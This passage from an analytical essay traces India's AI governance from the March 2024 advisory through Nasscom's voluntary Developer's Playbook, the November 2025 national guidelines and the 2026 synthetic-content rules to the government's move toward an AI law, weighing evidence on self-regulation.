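Under the 1 March advisory, the chatbot is "unreliable" and the startup is probably a "platform", so the founders have to write to the ministry and wait. They don't know what evidence to send or when they will get an answer. They must also label the output and file a status report by 16 March. They could instead rely on Chandrasekhar's post exempting startups and launch without waiting. They would probably be safe, but an investor's lawyer might not like an exemption that exists only on social media.

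The founders can launch the same day under the 15 March version, without any official seeing the product first. They have to add a notice that answers may be wrong and a pop-up that users must accept. Their other duties are vaguer. They should keep users from generating unlawful content, guard against bias, and mark any text that could serve as misinformation, although a hidden marker in plain text is lost when someone retypes it.

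If the chatbot falsely tells users that a named shopkeeper has a conviction for fraud, the shopkeeper can sue under either version of the advisory. The warning label might help the defence in court, but Chandrasekhar had already said that calling a product unreliable does not excuse it. Safe harbour might not help, since the chatbot generated the statement itself.

### Nasscom's response and the dispute over who wanted the advisory

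Nasscom welcomed the revision in a statement on 16 March. The ministry had now left the decision to release a model with the developer, as Nasscom's own 2023 guidelines had done. Bose's published remarks do not mention the episode.

It is less clear who in government wanted the permission clause. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not the IT ministry's idea. This would explain why a ministry that favoured light regulation issued it, and why it backed down so quickly. But the official was anonymous, and people at the ministry had a motive to disown an unpopular document. AZB & Partners, relying on press reports, say instead that the recommendations came from the ministry's own discussions on the Digital India Act. Chandrasekhar's early enthusiasm fits that account better, though a junior minister might have defended the advisory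 in public regardless of who had asked for it.

### What the withdrawal left in place

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, read the revision as a turn to self-regulation, in which the government trusted companies to balance innovation against risk but kept "the hammer" nearby. That reading is right about the decision that mattered most to industry, because after 15 March companies decided for themselves whether a model was ready, how to test it and what to tell the ministry about the results.

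The government had given up checking models before release but kept its power to act against companies afterwards, so "self-regulation" is too strong a word for what was left. The ministry still wanted immediate compliance with the second advisory, which, according to Mohanty and Sahu, remained in force in November 2024. AZB & Partners considered the advisory non-binding because its provisions are recommendations and the ministry had not issued it under any applicable section of the Act. But the Act, the IT Rules and the criminal law had been binding before March and stayed so.

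After the change, developers no longer had to guess whether an official would approve their models, but they still had to guess how much testing a court would consider enough. Neither version of the advisory set a standard for that.

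## Voluntary measures as national policy, and the evidence on them, 2024 to 2026

Eight months after the ministry dropped its permission requirement, Nasscom published *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (2024), a voluntary framework it produced with the law firm Anand and Anand. The Playbook gives developers a much more detailed list of things to check before and after they release an AI system. Bose was one of four people who directed the work, so it is probably the best available guide to what "self-governance" means in practice.

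### How the Developer's Playbook works

The Playbook has three guides. One covers discriminative models, which sort data into classes or predict outcomes, as a credit-scoring model does. Another covers generative models, and the third covers applications, meaning finished software that uses either kind of model. Each guide follows a system through four stages, lists the risks at each, and gives "risk mitigation prompts", which are instructions to check, test or document something. Most of the risks appear in all three guides.

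| Stage | Main risks | Examples of what developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The system does not suit its purpose, or nobody is clearly responsible for it | Write down the intended use, who might be harmed and how to measure errors; settle responsibilities in contracts |
| Data | Privacy violations, biased or illegal outputs, unauthorised use of data, security breaches | Get consent where the law requires it; check licences; keep child abuse material and weapons information out of the data |
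| Design and testing | Misuse of other firms' models or code, weak security, lack of transparency | Stress-test the system, stage attacks on it to find weaknesses, keep a way to shut it down, publish documentation |
| Deployment | Uncontrolled release, misuse by other people | Release to a small group first, monitor performance, handle complaints, be ready to withdraw the system |

The guide for discriminative models lists two more risks at the testing stage: users may be unable to get an explanation of an output, and auditors may be unable to interpret the model. These risks matter most where a model affects somebody's rights or safety.

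If the founders of the Hindi chatbot in Pune followed the Playbook, they would check that the owner of their underlying model allows this use, test the chatbot for invented facts, publish its known limitations and release it to a few hundred users first. If it then called an innocent shopkeeper a fraudster, the shopkeeper could complain to a team responsible for responding, and the founders could show a court a record of their testing. But they would still not know how many invented facts are too many, because Nasscom lets developers choose their own performance measures and sets no pass mark.

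The Playbook is more practical than Nasscom's 2023 guidelines. It refers developers to specific tools, such as Microsoft's template for impact assessments and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. Nasscom tells developers not to read any prompt rigidly, and says the Playbook does not assign responsibility among the parties involved in a system. One reason is that a developer who releases an open-source model may have no way to monitor what others do with it. That is fair, but companies that deploy somebody else's model often need to know mainly who is responsible for what.

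Two other features weaken it. Nasscom defines a developer as a "natural person", so the prompts are addressed to individuals. An engineer can check whether the company has a complaints procedure but may not have the authority to create one. Nasscom also tells developers to "register your constraints" for auditors if a person withdraws consent for the use of their data and deleting it is technically infeasible. Removing one person's data from a trained model can be very hard, but recording the difficulty would not by itself satisfy a legal duty to erase the data.

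Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, wrote the Playbook's foreword. He called voluntary adherence to responsible AI principles critical and said the Playbook fitted the safety work of the IndiaAI Mission. His foreword clearly endorsed the Playbook but gave companies no legal protection. Singh also wrote that such commitments prepare industry for "evolving regulations", so he evidently didn't expect India to rely on voluntary measures alone. He hoped feedback would help turn the Playbook into an "implementable and actionable guide", which suggests he thought it was not quite one yet.

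### The national guidelines of November 2025

In January 2025 the ministry published a government subcommittee's draft report, which recommended voluntary commitments. Mohanty quotes the subcommittee's view that industry initiatives "to demonstrate self-governance" could greatly increase trust in AI. Bose's profiles also use the term "self-governance". The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, and in July the ministry appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review them. The committee's report, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), came out on 5 November.

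The committee recommended that companies adopt voluntary principles, standards and codes, publish reports on the risks of their systems, and give people a way to report harm. It wanted these measures to be proportionate to the risk, with extra safeguards in areas such as health and finance. It added that regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory "as the industry matures".

Each sector's regulator would remain responsible for enforcement. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, would handle AI in banking. The national guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". This would discourage, but not rule out, another permission requirement like the one in March 2024. A weakness of this plan, which the committee acknowledges, is that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to manage AI risks or oversee deployment.

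The committee favoured graded liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its role, the level of risk and how much care it took. If a hospital used an AI system that missed a tumour, the model's developer, the firm that adapted it for radiology and the hospital might each bear a share. The committee did not say how large the shares should be, and left the government to work out the principles. It concluded that safe harbour probably does not cover many systems that generate or modify content, and asked for amendments to the Information Technology Act to settle how the law classifies them.

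The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms to it, and sector regulators could run local databases in a common format. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. This should produce more reports than a system that punishes companies for reporting, but a company could still choose not to report an embarrassing failure.

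Two new bodies would coordinate all this: an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser to the government, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The proposal did not give any of the three the power to fine companies or license models.

The committee's best-known conclusion was that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". It reasoned that existing law already covers many harms. For instance, criminal law and the Information Technology Act apply to impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection act applies to the use of personal data without consent. But the committee also called for an urgent review of the gaps. One possible gap is in the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could determine a foetus's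 sex by misusing an AI model that reads medical scans. The committee's long-term plan included new laws for emerging risks, which left room for an AI statute later.

Nasscom said in its response that the guidelines nearly repeated its own position, though it still wanted any amendments limited to proven gaps in current law. Debjani Ghosh, Nasscom's former president, sat on both the subcommittee and the drafting committee, and Singh and Mohanty also sat on the drafting committee. Nasscom's view had become government policy, but this is weak evidence that the view is correct, since some of the same people had helped to form both the view and the policy.

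### Binding rules on synthetic content

Meanwhile, the ministry had begun writing binding rules on deepfakes. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) dates the draft to October 2025, a month before the national guidelines. The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026).

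The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that someone has created or altered with software so that it looks or sounds real. They exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The main duties are these:

- Services that offer tools for making or spreading synthetic content must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata.
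- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an official notice or court order. The old limit was 36 hours, and the change applies to unlawful content in general, as Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) explains.
- Platforms must remind users at least every three months that breaking the rules can cost them their accounts.

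*India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that intermediaries have wider duties to detect unlawful material themselves.

Labelling went from advice to obligation in about two years. The ministry asked for labels in its March 2024 advisory, whose legal force was doubtful, and Nasscom's Playbook asked generative AI developers to make "reasonable efforts" to label outputs. The 2026 rules have a firmer basis because the ministry made them under its rule-making powers in the Information Technology Act, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). Platforms' due-diligence duties now extend to AI-generated content. Unlike the advisory, the rules don't cover plain text, so the Hindi chatbot would need no label unless it also produced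 speech or pictures.

The ministry turned the draft into law in about four months, which weakens the argument that binding rules cannot keep pace with AI. But the three-hour deadline gives platforms little time to question a government notice, and Apar Gupta's earlier worry about ministers controlling what stays online also applies.

### The government's turn towards an AI law

On 19 December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. In January 2026 the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that a law was not ruled out. By 3 July he was saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He said existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes. He gave no date for a bill.

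Krishnan gave part of the reason two weeks later, when he said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some of the most advanced models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He wanted rules that bind AI platforms without stifling innovation.

Vaishnaw, the minister who had told Parliament in 2023 that the government was not considering a law, promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. The paper would focus on safety and deepfakes. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he still expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks and said legislation alone could not govern the technology. On 23 October he said that the risks now warranted a law, according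 to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The consultation paper did not appear on time. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That somewhat supports Bose's point about the pace of change, since the technology had apparently moved while officials were still preparing their questions about it. The government had also promised a draft of the Digital India Act in 2023 and never circulated one, so companies have reason to doubt the timetable. Until the paper comes out, nobody outside government can tell whether the law would require approvals and incident reports, or would mostly turn existing voluntary measures into duties.

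### Whether voluntary rules work

Indian policy centred on voluntary measures for most of this period, but the published evidence on them is mostly opinion. The most detailed account is from Mohanty, whose interviewees all spoke anonymously. Most people in government, industry and civil society accepted some role for self-regulation but wanted different things from it.

Government officials wanted companies to obey existing law, be able to prove it, and adapt global principles to India, where bias can follow caste, religion and language. Mohanty reports a tacit understanding that the government is watching the results and will bring in binding rules if voluntary ones fail.

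Some executives told Mohanty they would take part only if a framework was purely voluntary and unenforceable. Others said that adapting products to local conditions was slow and difficult, and that the number of frameworks had caused "commitment fatigue". They also worried that disclosing details of models and training data would expose trade secrets. These difficulties are real, but outsiders would need testing for caste bias and disclosure of training data to check whether self-regulation was working, so companies' promises become harder to judge as they win more exceptions.

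Civil society groups were the most sceptical. They argued that self-regulation is self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour when nobody can hold companies to account. They pointed to how companies already handle personal data and bias against marginalised groups, and to how little companies reveal about either. Many still thought voluntary measures were useful if binding rules ran alongside them.

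I think the sceptics' argument is strongest where the person harmed is not the customer.

A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool did not choose the tool and will probably never learn why it rejected them. The employer who bought it may not notice the bias, so the vendor's reputation may not suffer. Reputational pressure works better against failures that users can see, such as a chatbot inventing facts.

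Mohanty's interviewees also disagreed about high-risk uses. Some would confine self-regulation to low-risk systems, where mistakes do less harm and companies can develop good practice before anyone relies on it for riskier ones. Others would extend it to high-risk systems, because existing company practices already cover the low-risk ones and companies have more reputation to lose when the stakes are high. They also argued that regulators could watch the voluntary efforts to learn where binding rules were needed. In medicine, however, patients are harmed by the mistakes regulators learn from. The interviewees leaned towards starting with low-risk uses and expanding only after careful evaluation. For the most serious risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, Mohanty expected binding rules to be necessary.

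Mohanty doubts that self-regulation will work without incentives, and proposes several kinds:

- Financial: preference in public contracts, grants from the IndiaAI Mission, or computing credits from investors for startups that sign up.
- Regulatory: access to sandboxes, and guarantees that voluntary disclosures will not cost companies their intellectual property.
- Technical: simple software tools that a small firm can add to its product.
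- Reputational: public recognition for companies that make commitments.

The drafting committee later recommended a similar list. Mohanty concedes that incentives are harder to design for many companies than for a few, which is a problem for an association as large as Nasscom. One suggestion is to start with a few leading firms and add others gradually.

In the same paper, Mohanty writes that companies feel more pressure to follow a voluntary framework when the body behind it has legal authority. The IT ministry and the Reserve Bank therefore carry more weight than the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body. If so, voluntary rules depend partly on the possibility of binding ones, and a government that promised never to regulate would weaken them.

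Nasscom surveyed 574 executives about responsible AI in October and November 2025. Its headline figure, "nearly 60%" with mature frameworks in place, is a share of the companies that felt confident about scaling AI responsibly, not of all the companies surveyed. If half of the 574 had been confident, for example, the figure would represent about 170 of them.

The link between confidence and maturity is also less informative than it looks, because executives rated their own companies on both, and someone who thinks well of their company's practices is likely to rate it favourably each time. Executives also had some reason to give answers that suited a trade body that campaigns for self-governance, and companies that care about responsible AI were probably more willing to respond. The survey can show what executives say their companies have adopted, but testing whether those frameworks prevent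 harm would require auditing a sample of companies, or comparing incidents at firms that follow a framework with those at firms that do not. The proposed incident database could eventually supply some of that data, if companies report to it.

Nasscom's leaders have become more open to regulation over the same period. In January 2026 Rajesh Nambiar, by then the association's president, said that regulation can enable innovation. Two years earlier, Ghosh had warned against focusing on it too much. In June, after a closed-door meeting with the UN human rights office, Nasscom said the next phase of governance "must be rooted in practical implementation", according to IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). Neither statement is a request for an AI statute. But Nambiar's view is consistent with the complaints about uncertainty at Nasscom's 2023 roundtable, because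 a company that knows which tests a regulator expects can at least plan for them.
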